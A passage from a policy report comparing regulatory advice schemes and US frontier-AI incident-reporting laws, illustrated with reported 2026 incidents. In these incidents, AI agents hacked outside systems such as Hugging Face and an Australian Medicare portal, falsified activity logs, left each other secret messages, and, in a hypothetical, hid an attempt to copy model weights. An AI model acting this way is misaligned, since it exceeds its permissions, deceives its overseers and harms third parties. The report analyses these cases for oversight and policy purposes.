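The regulators attached a non-confidential version of their advice to the published cases, which makes them more detailed than summaries. One applicant, "Business H", offered translation, dyslexia-friendly formatting and replies from an avatar, mainly to help social housing providers communicate with tenants. In DRCF's *Regulatory Considerations for Building AI-Powered Accessible Digital Services* (2025), the ICO told Business H that recording a user's dyslexia would count as handling health data and require an extra legal justification. Neither would apply if it offered the formatting without storing anything about the user's condition.

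Another company can design its product around that answer. Much of the rest is less helpful to a reader who already knows the law. Business H had to work out for itself whether it or its partners were legally responsible for the data, and the FCA referred it to a policy review and a consultation paper.

None of the eight cases in DRCF's *Case Studies* is about the safety of a frontier model. The closest came from "Business B", which sells software that helps prevent outages caused by flaws in other companies' products. It asked whether firms should manage ordinary software defects the same way as security vulnerabilities. That question is about how a company protects its own systems, whereas the developer in the hacking case wants to know whether it may sell a tool that breaks into other people's systems.

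The Hub probably couldn't have answered the developer anyway. It advised only on laws that the four regulators enforce, and its conditions gave the National Security and Investment Act as one law outside its scope. Its fastest answer took 93 days, which would have been too late for a release planned within weeks.

### Did the Hub help anyone else?

The DRCF hired a consultancy, the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, to evaluate the pilot. Participants said that they understood the rules better, felt more confident and had saved time and money. One said it would otherwise have launched in the UK without knowing which requirements existed. Another said the advice had given it a competitive advantage, which should shrink once rivals can read the case study.

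These reports come from firms that had just received free help, so they are reasonable evidence that the advice was useful to those who asked. The main reason to publish the case studies was to benefit other firms. The DRCF says they reached other businesses, but it gives no figure for how many read them or changed anything as a result. It did count 3.1 million LinkedIn impressions for its advertising campaign.

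The evaluators recommended keeping the Hub and expanding it modestly, alongside broader work on particular topics. In October 2025 the DRCF launched a successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, whose first topic was AI agents that act without step-by-step instructions. It held webinars, policy sessions and two roundtables. It also invited written views but did not intend to issue advice or guidance in response, according to A&O Shearman's *UK DRCF launches new Thematic Innovation Hub*.

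In April 2026, DRCF (2026) published eight lessons from this work, most of which firms had told the regulators. For example, an agent's authority to look for a mortgage could expire once the customer has one. Other companies may find that idea useful, but no regulator confirmed that adopting it would satisfy the law. The new format therefore gives each company less to rely on than the old one did, although it reaches more companies at once.

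### A sandbox report and the guidance that followed

The ICO also runs its own sandbox, where it works with a company on a product for several months. It then publishes an exit report that names the company, whereas in the EU either side can keep the exit report private.

Yoti, a British identity company, makes software that estimates people's ages from pictures of their faces. It used the sandbox because it wanted to extend the software to younger children. One question was whether the software handled "special category" data, which UK law protects more strictly. In the 2022 exit report, the ICO accepted that it did not, because the software estimated ages without identifying anyone.

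The ICO's general guidance on biometric data, published in February 2024, makes the same distinction. Data about someone's face or voice become special category data when an organisation uses them to identify that person uniquely. The lesson therefore appeared in general guidance about two years later. But the distinction was already in the wording of UK data protection law, and the ICO might well have written the same guidance without Yoti.

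The report was useful mainly before general guidance existed, when a rival with similar software could see how the ICO had applied the law to a real product. A frontier developer could use the sandbox to ask about personal data in its training set, but the ICO has no authority to decide whether a model's hacking ability is too dangerous to release.

### Japan's answer on AI contract review

Since 2014, companies in Japan have been able to ask the government whether a planned business falls under an existing law. The company describes its plan to the ministry responsible for its industry, which forwards the question to the ministry in charge of the law. The answer normally takes about a month, and the government publishes the outcome, usually without naming the company.

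In 2022 a company asked Japan's Ministry of Justice about software that uses AI to review contracts. Article 72 of Japan's Attorney Act makes it a crime for anyone but a lawyer to handle legal cases for pay. On June 6 the ministry replied that the service might violate that article. The question was about who may do legal work, and the ministry did not consider whether the software was safe or accurate.

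The reply covered one planned service, but several companies were already selling similar software. A private reply would have worried only the company that asked, but now the other companies' customers could read that a ministry thought such a product might be illegal. They could not tell which features would make it illegal.

The market survived. Later that month LegalForce, one of the leading sellers, announced that it had raised ¥13.7 billion from investors. The investors had probably agreed to most of the terms before the reply came out, so the deal is only weak evidence that they thought the reply was harmless.

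The ministry issued general guidelines on August 1, 2023, almost 14 months after the reply. Under them, a service breaks Article 72 only if it meets three conditions:

- the provider is paid for it;
- it deals with a "legal case", which generally requires an actual or likely dispute;
- it does legal work, such as giving an opinion on what a contract means in law.

Software that reviews a settlement between two companies in a dispute could meet the second condition, but software that reviews a routine order between companies that have long traded without trouble normally would not. Software that only shows where a contract's wording differs from a template does not do legal work in this sense. Even a service that meets all three conditions is lawful if lawyers use it as an aid and check the results themselves.

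Unlike the 2022 reply, the guidelines identified features that sellers could change and customers they could safely serve. A safety regulator could cause similar uncertainty by announcing that releasing a model with a certain ability "may" be unlawful. If it isn't ready to explain which releases would be unlawful, it may do less harm by waiting a few weeks to publish.

### South Korea's confirmation procedure

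South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. A company must check for itself whether its system qualifies, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the result. The ministry has 30 days to reply, can take up to 30 more, and can consult a committee of experts.

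The answer tells the company whether it must meet the duties for high-impact systems, such as managing risks, arranging human oversight and keeping records. It isn't a permit to sell the product. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which gave companies less reason to seek certainty in 2026.

The Act lets the ministry issue guidelines with criteria and examples, but doesn't require it to publish its answers to individual companies. If the ministry keeps those answers private, a second company with a similar system will have to ask the same question. The ministry could avoid that by adding anonymized versions of real cases to its examples.

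A frontier developer might use the confirmation procedure to ask whether a hospital product built on its model is high-impact. The procedure is less suited to the hacking case because it classifies systems mainly by the field in which people use them. The Act deals separately with the safety of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and the procedure does not determine whether a developer may release such a model.

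### The AI Security Institute publishes results

AISI is part of the British government and tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The industry association techUK (2024) described it as a supplementary layer of oversight, not a regulator. AISI said in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that the science was too young for its tests to certify a model as safe.

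AISI's first results, in May 2024, covered five models that it called red, purple, green, blue and yellow. It declined to say which companies had made them, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The results showed readers what models in general could do, but they didn't help a company choose between two of them. By November that year, AISI was publishing results under the models' names.

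In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and published its findings within two weeks of Anthropic announcing the model. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on hacking exercises for experts, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

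AISI explained in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that its simulated network was an easier target than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. The model in the hacking case beats a patched and monitored network more often than not, so its developer could conclude that the model was probably more capable than AISI had shown Mythos to be. But the developer would not learn what officials expected it to do next. In the post, AISI advises organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems, but makes no recommendation to Anthropic about the release.

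AISI's findings inform officials' day-to-day contact with companies and help those companies decide how to release models, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Some of the results are public, but the advice officials base on them mostly stays private.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described the model as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within the limits of its task. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors raised 34 of the more serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

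AISI published a less reassuring result on September 28. In its simulations, Astra made unauthorized attacks on its target's software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reported that this happened in 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's filters on hacking requests switched off. Both findings can be true, because a model can behave differently in ordinary coding than in a simulated attack. But a customer who read only OpenAI's launch material would have expected Astra to be safer in general.

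AISI published its own post 25 days after the launch, although it had tested a pre-release version. Socket, a software security company, discussed the evaluation around the time of the launch, so the result was not entirely secret before AISI's post. AISI may have needed the time to finish its analysis, but customers were choosing whether to use Astra during those weeks.

### What a developer can withhold or delay

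AISI has no power to demand a model, so a developer can keep the most from it by refusing access. In 2024, three of the four major developers had reportedly failed to give AISI the early access it asked for, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. Access has become much more common since then but remains voluntary.

A developer can also limit the tests by handing its model over late. AISI estimated in 2024 that its quickest automated tests took one to two weeks, including the report. More thorough tests took another week or two, and the deepest could take several weeks. If a developer gives AISI a model ten days before launch, AISI may have time only for the automated tests, which it trusts least.

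The institute then decides what to publish. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, AISI says only that it will "aim" to release a selection of results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Developers can therefore expect AISI to leave out their trade secrets, and might argue that these include details of their safeguards. AISI also keeps details of its methods confidential so that developers can't tailor their models to the tests.

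AISI has published results that embarrassed both the developers and itself. On August 4, 2026, it disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 actions against outside systems during its tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI had given the models access to the live internet. OpenAI's published account says that the models had not been told how they could and could not use that access, and that AISI considered this a possible cause. Others who test such models can draw a practical lesson from this. In October, AISI published two more posts, on its new security measures and on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

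AISI's publications also partly make up for American secrecy. In July 2026, a month after CAISI, the US testing centre, reportedly stopped publishing, AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. It is less certain that the US government would let AISI publish joint results on an unreleased American model.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Time taken | What others can read | Frontier safety questions |
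|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI and Digital Hub | 93–169 days | Most of the answer, usually without the firm's name | None in the eight published cases |
| ICO sandbox | Months of joint work | An exit report that names the company | None known; it covers data protection |
| Japan's grey-zone system | About a month; almost 14 more for the guidelines on contract review | The question and a short answer | None known; the contract case was about legal scope |
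| South Korea's confirmation | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | General criteria and examples | None known; it classifies uses of AI |
| AISI | Under two weeks after the announcement for Mythos; 25 days after launch for Astra | Selected test results, with the model's name | Regularly, but it cannot approve a release |

The Hub gave 20 answers in a year, which is few for an economy with thousands of AI companies but would be plenty for the handful of frontier developers. The waiting time and the lack of an official with authority over the question would hold those developers back more than the number of answers. South Korea's deadline is the most realistic for a planned release, though even 30 days would use up most of the time available in the hacking case.

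Removing the asker's name protected Business H, but it would protect a frontier developer much less. AISI stopped using colour names in place of real ones within months, and a regulator that advises frontier developers could likewise name them in the summaries it publishes after the launch.

The summaries helped other firms most when they identified the fact the answer depended on. For Business H, that fact was whether the company stored a user's condition. In Japan's guidelines, it was often whether the parties were in a dispute. AISI's post on Mythos contains nothing comparable, because AISI was measuring an ability, not judging a release. In the hacking case, a useful summary would explain whether officials objected to the ability itself or only to filters that users could get around. A rival with stronger filters would then know whether it could go ahead.

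## What do binding reporting duties bring out that advice does not?

A reporting duty can reveal failures that no firm would mention when asking for advice. But the three US states with such duties for frontier developers define a reportable incident so narrowly that the best-known AI break-ins of 2026 probably fell outside all three laws. Outsiders learned of those break-ins from the companies, the victims and journalists. So far, outsiders have learned more from the safety documents these laws require developers to publish than from the incident reports they require.

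### Silence gets a price

In the second section's calculation, a developer that asked for advice got a useful answer, but one that reports an incident gets none. Suppose it would lose 3 points from exposure and another 3 from the added risk of enforcement. Without a duty to report, it would have little reason to do so.

A reporting duty penalizes silence, like the fines for chemical spills in the second section. Suppose the penalty is 20 points and a developer loses 6 points by reporting an incident. If the authorities discover one hidden incident in ten, staying silent loses the developer 2 points on average, so it still does better by hiding the incident. If they discover half, staying silent loses it 10 points on average, so it does better by reporting. A state can therefore get more reports by raising the penalty or by making incidents harder to hide.

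The penalties are small for large developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and only for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so each violation costs them at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act sets no fine if they don't. A large developer probably has more to fear from customers and officials discovering that it hid something.

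The developer also decides how hard to look for incidents. SB 53 requires it to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a developer that never looks may never have to report. A large developer must publish and follow a procedure for identifying incidents, but it writes that procedure itself.

Searching for incidents to report can be expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour by its models. Two days of that search cost as much as SB 53's highest fine for one violation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach other organisations'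 security. Such a requirement would stop developers from avoiding reports by not searching, and would make OpenAI's competitors pay for similar searches.

### Three laws from one template

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's SB 53. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's final text, an amendment that replaced the original Act and brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted its law in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds.

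| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Closely similar thresholds | Closely similar thresholds |
| What developers publish | Large developers' safety frameworks; a transparency report with each new model | Safety protocols and related documents, with redactions allowed | Safety framework; from 2028, results of a yearly independent audit |
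| What the state gets in confidence | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports, through a new office in the financial regulator | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
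| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Protection from public disclosure | Exempt from the state's public-records law | Officials must guard reports and limit access to staff who need them | Exemption for certain incident reports |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

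Two of the entries come from accounts written before the laws were final. The higher New York penalty comes from eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, and the Illinois public-records exemption from Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026).

New York's deadline is harder to put off than California's. The text published by the New York State Senate gives a developer 72 hours from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait for its lawyers to decide whether the event counts as one. But a report sent within three days will often contain less than one sent after California's 15, and neither state requires the developer to amend its report when more facts emerge.

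From 2028, Illinois will require an independent auditor to check each year whether a large developer has followed the Act and to explain every deviation. Law firms disagree about how much of this the public will see. Skadden, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), expects a redacted copy of the audit report and a summary, while Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, mentions only a high-level summary. A rival could learn a good deal from a list of deviations, but probably not much from the developer's own summary.

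### One incident under SB 53

All three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It has to be one of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
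- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

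Suppose a large developer in California uses an unreleased model as a programming assistant. On March 1, 2027, its security team finds that the model has been falsifying the log of its actions and used the false log to hide an attempt to copy its weights to an outside server. The model was not being tested for deception at the time. The developer concludes that the event meets the definition.

The developer has until March 16 to report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which runs a confidential online portal for such reports. A few paragraphs would be enough to give the required information: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. The Act requires Cal OES to review the report, but not to reply or tell the developer whether its repairs are adequate.

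Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may, but don't have to, pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A journalist can't get it under the public-records law. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use have even fewer readers, because the Act doesn't list them among the documents officials may pass on. Those summaries could contain the earliest warning that a model had started to behave in this way.

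The incident would then appear in the state's annual report for the legislature and the governor, probably in January 2028, about ten months after the developer found it. The Act requires that report to be anonymised and aggregated. A rival might read that Cal OES had reviewed one case of a model deceiving its developer during internal use. The rival would learn that the danger is real and might check its own logs, but it would not find out how the model reached the log, which monitor caught it, or whether the fix worked. A researcher could count such cases from year to year, but with so few developers the count might go from 1 to 2 by chance.

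Because there are only a handful of developers, Cal OES would find it hard to publish separate anonymous accounts as NASA does for pilots. It could still describe the kind of control that failed and what would have caught the problem earlier, which would help other developers without necessarily identifying the company.

The first annual report is due from January 1, 2027, and may contain very little. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

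### Would the laws have caught the incidents of 2026?

Hugging Face detected the July break-in and stopped it without OpenAI's help, KQED reported. Hugging Face told the public about the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own agents were responsible. At the August hearing, a deputy director of Cal OES said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more cautious view in July. The attack caused no known injury and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. They thought one could argue that the models had deceived OpenAI, and noted that outsiders did not know whether the models had tried to hide their actions. They thought the hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk.

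Some of the missing evidence came out in late August, when METR reported that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs and left one another secret messages. That makes the case for deception considerably stronger than it was when Cal OES gave its answer, though the condition about catastrophic risk would still have to be met. The state's decision depended on facts like these, but it had no report that supplied them. Arnold and Llerena object to this feature of the laws because a company has to establish much of what happened before anyone can tell whether it must report.

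OpenAI controlled how much the voluntary investigation could reveal. It had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, but limited the outside investigators to 18 days from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A developer can reasonably keep an investigation short so that the findings come out quickly, but these terms left out what a regulator would most want to ask about, which is what the company knew before the attack and what it did about it.

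Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations. The tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, and a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that one company's disclosure can pressure another to disclose, though Anthropic may already have been preparing its own. SB 53 did not cover these breaches either, Mission Local reported. Even if it had, its 15-day reporting deadline would have run from when Anthropic discovered the breaches, not from April.

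Google did not confirm a case from May until September, after a press report. That month Reuters also linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. The state definitions would cover such cases only if someone suffered serious harm or the model dangerously deceived its own developer, and normally neither happens when a model breaks into a stranger's website.

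The New York and Illinois laws could not have required any of these reports in 2026, because they had not yet taken effect. Their shorter deadlines would not have changed the result anyway, because both laws use the same definition as California's.

### Eighty-four days to an Australian inbox

The best-documented delay is in Australia, where the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages in November. On June 18, US time, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

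OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing old test and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at a public address for security tips. Staff saw the message about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office heard on September 19.

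OpenAI took about 55 of the 84 days between the break-in and the email to record the incident, and another 29 to tell the agency. A reporting deadline could have shortened only those 29 days. The first 55 depended on how well OpenAI monitored its agents. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by about August 27, two weeks before it did. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen around August 15.

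The incident almost certainly fell outside the definition, because the agent got around a foreign website's controls and there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI. Even if it had been reportable, the report would have gone to Californian officials. They could have sent it to Washington, but the Act does not list foreign governments or victims as recipients. A separate duty to notify any organisation whose systems a model has broken into would have helped Australia more than a faster report to California.

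OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but now thought it better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that the agency might never have found the breach on its own. This is good evidence that voluntary disclosure revealed a real problem, but also that a company can wait a month when nobody has set it a deadline. On September 16, six days after the email, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models without mentioning Medicare. Its new reporting policy puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

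The Australian government also wanted some secrecy. Before ministers announced the breach, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it unless both sides agreed. Officials who receive a report may have their own reasons to delay telling the public, such as fixing the flaw first or avoiding embarrassment. The government is now considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this.

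### What happens to a firm that speaks up?

Companies have reason to worry that their disclosures will lead to enforcement. California's Attorney General announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Australia set up a taskforce that would consider whether the Medicare breach was a crime, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November were also about incidents the companies had disclosed.

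The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is a less clear case. On September 30 an official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, that disclosure didn't cause the investigation, though the FTC can still use anything the companies have published since.

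Confidential reporting to California would not remove this risk. SB 53 keeps reports from the public, but it allows officials to send them to the federal government and does not bar enforcers from using them. The Attorney General, who brings cases under the Act, can also pass the reports on. Pilots who report to NASA have much better protection. A developer's lawyer would therefore have good reason to disclose little in the "short and plain statement".

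Full immunity would weaken a company's incentive to prevent incidents, as it would for the factory spills. A state could instead forbid using a company's report to punish it for discovering a problem late or monitoring poorly, while keeping it liable for harm to others.

The Medicare case suggests that delay can do a company more damage than disclosure. Much of the prime minister's public anger was about how long OpenAI took to disclose and its use of a public inbox. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It may have concluded that disclosures after the first few would do it little harm, or that somebody would find the incidents anyway.

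### Employees can raise the odds of discovery

Officials are more likely to learn of a concealed incident if employees can safely tell them. In the calculation at the start of this section, an engineer who might call the Attorney General could raise the chance of discovery from one in ten to one in two, enough to make reporting cheaper for the company than concealment.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with directors and officers every quarter. An employee who sues needs to show only that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The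 company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed this group. A programmer who finds a falsified log while doing other work may not be covered, and a contractor isn't an employee. The chapter also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist.

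The high threshold for incidents weakens the protection further. If a member of OpenAI's safety staff had wanted to tell officials about the Medicare breach in August, the new protection might not have applied, because the breach was probably neither a catastrophic risk nor a violation of SB 53. California's general whistleblower law could still have helped, since it covers employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of any law, and breaking into a computer system may be one. But the employee would have had to work out whether that law applied, probably with a lawyer, before speaking.

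Illinois goes further on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section heading on whistleblowers, so employees in New York would have to rely on other laws.

### The developer still sets its own limit

The developer in the hacking case would have nothing to report under any of the three laws. Its engineers told the model to attack a copy of a network, the model did so, and nobody was harmed. A model's ability to hack, however advanced, is not in itself a critical safety incident.

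SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, before or at a model's release, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part played by outside evaluators. It must also have published a framework that sets out the thresholds it uses and what it does when a model crosses them. Rivals can compare these documents, and critics can check whether the company did what it said it would. The leading developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but a large developer in California can now be fined for breaking its own.

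In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. OpenAI disputed the claim and said that a passage in its safety report merely clarified ambiguous wording in its framework. The group could make a specific accusation because it had a public text to quote. The dispute also gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to violate.

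The developer doesn't learn from any of this whether its safeguards are good enough. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Two developers could reach opposite decisions about the same ability and both comply, as they could under the EU's code.

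The law's defenders see it as a way to collect evidence for later rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step and want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors to the paper have since joined organisations with a stake in the result, including Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI. The defenders' argument is sound if the evidence arrives, but reporting under a definition that misses the Hugging Face attack will produce little of it.

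California also gave its officials few ways to turn reports into guidance. The state's technology department can recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and developer, but only the legislature can make them. Cal OES may let developers comply with an equivalent federal reporting standard, even one in a guidance document. Non-binding federal guidance would then bind any developer that chose this route, because departing from it would violate state law.

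New York's new office has broader power to make rules. If several developers reported models that falsified logs, the office might be able to require better monitoring, or at least explain which failures it expects developers to report. It would still need a separate decision, and perhaps a new law, before it could tell the developer in the hacking case whether to release its model.

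## What other arrangements have been proposed for frontier AI?

Most proposals for governing frontier AI would give the developer in the hacking case somebody to ask. Depending on the proposal, this could be a regulator applying a broad duty, an agency with written minimum standards, an authority in another jurisdiction or a private assessor. The proposals also differ in how much of the answer a rival could read, and several hardly address this.

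### A broad duty and close supervision

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett and colleagues, 2024) examines how specific the law on frontier AI should be. It contrasts rules, such as a motorway speed limit, with principles, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Under a rule, lawmakers decide in advance what a developer must do, while under a principle, the developer decides first and the regulator judges afterwards whether that was good enough.

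One proposal is to start with principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks of frontier AI to an acceptable level, and to supervise developers closely. Before a release, a developer might have to submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough). Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Outside experts would test the models and check whether companies had followed their own policies.

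Their main reason is that developers know more than officials do. Developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and have full access to their own models. Officials would struggle to write detailed rules, but they could more easily judge whether a developer's plan is adequate. Companies can also obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

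Schuett and colleagues propose turning a principle into a rule once best practices have emerged and regulators have enough expertise. For each requirement, they ask how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear which behaviour would reduce it, and how much legal certainty matters. For example, lawmakers could already specify what categories of information developers must report about their models, but should not yet set the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, because experts disagree about it.

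A regulator can also move from rules towards principles. US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and loosened them from the 1990s, after the requirements proved burdensome and failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island. But the regulators initially knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology.

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, apply the principles-based approach to Britain. The Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding regulation of the most powerful models, but its AI update of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. They propose an independent regulator and three duties for frontier developers:

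- not to impose intolerable risks on society;
- to protect their models from theft;
- to give relevant information to regulators, users and companies that build on the models.

The law might cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or those within a factor of ten of the largest model at the time. The AI Security Institute could stay separate from the regulator and advise it, because developers may cooperate less with an institute that can punish them. The FAA handed pilots' reports to NASA for a similar reason. Ritchie and colleagues want the regulator to adapt its rules as the technology changes, but their plan for frontier models includes no test for when a principle should become a rule.

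Ritchie and his co-authors wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit that organised a conference on safety frameworks with the institute in 2024. The Centre doesn't sell models, but its research would probably have more influence if a regulator consulted outside experts.

The proposal addresses the objection that developers might leave the UK, a fairly small market, rather than accept new duties. It does so by building on commitments that many companies have already made. That makes departures less likely, but it also means the duties would change companies' behaviour less.

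More fundamentally, a developer learns little from a duty to avoid "intolerable" risks until an official applies it. If officials do that privately, in the developer's own offices, the real standard is whatever they have told each company. Schuett and his co-authors acknowledge that principles can lead to arbitrary decisions and gaps in accountability, and that regulators may come to favour the industry. They think frontier developers are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty, but that doesn't help the developers' customers, such as Legion, the small software company that lost access to Fable 5 without notice.

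Neither proposal would require the regulator to publish how it applied a principle to a particular model. The move to rules would therefore depend on officials choosing to write down what they had learned, which Cortez says the FDA failed to do for medical software.

### Federal standards for developers' own frameworks

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that helped lead the September letter asking Trump to publish the US framework, wants the government to write more of the standard itself. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes that each developer's safety framework be required to meet federal minimum standards. Developers would still write and publish their own frameworks, as California already requires of large developers.

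The plan would apply to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations, and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their frameworks would have to cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, the developer would explain how it tests for it, which results would make it act, and when it would notify the government. The regulator would publish every framework in a catalogue and revise the standards on a fixed schedule, drawing on the strongest measures that developers had shown to be practical.

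Under ARI's proposal, accredited private firms could eventually help decide whether a developer had followed its framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework was good enough. ARI wants developers to contribute to the standards but not write them. It notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. All three have a stake in how far a statute would let them judge whether their own frameworks are good enough.

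The standards and frameworks would be public, but the examiners' interpretation of them would be harder to find, because ARI doesn't propose publishing what examiners tell a particular developer. The examiners' combined findings would be used in the next revision of the standards, though ARI doesn't specify how often revisions would happen. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own AI research. The public would get summaries of the parts about safety and oversight, along with aggregated government reports.

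ARI campaigns for legislation, so it has an interest in making the current arrangement look bad. It writes that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases", but the public evidence shows only OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the June order against Anthropic. The case for written standards doesn't depend on ARI's claim.

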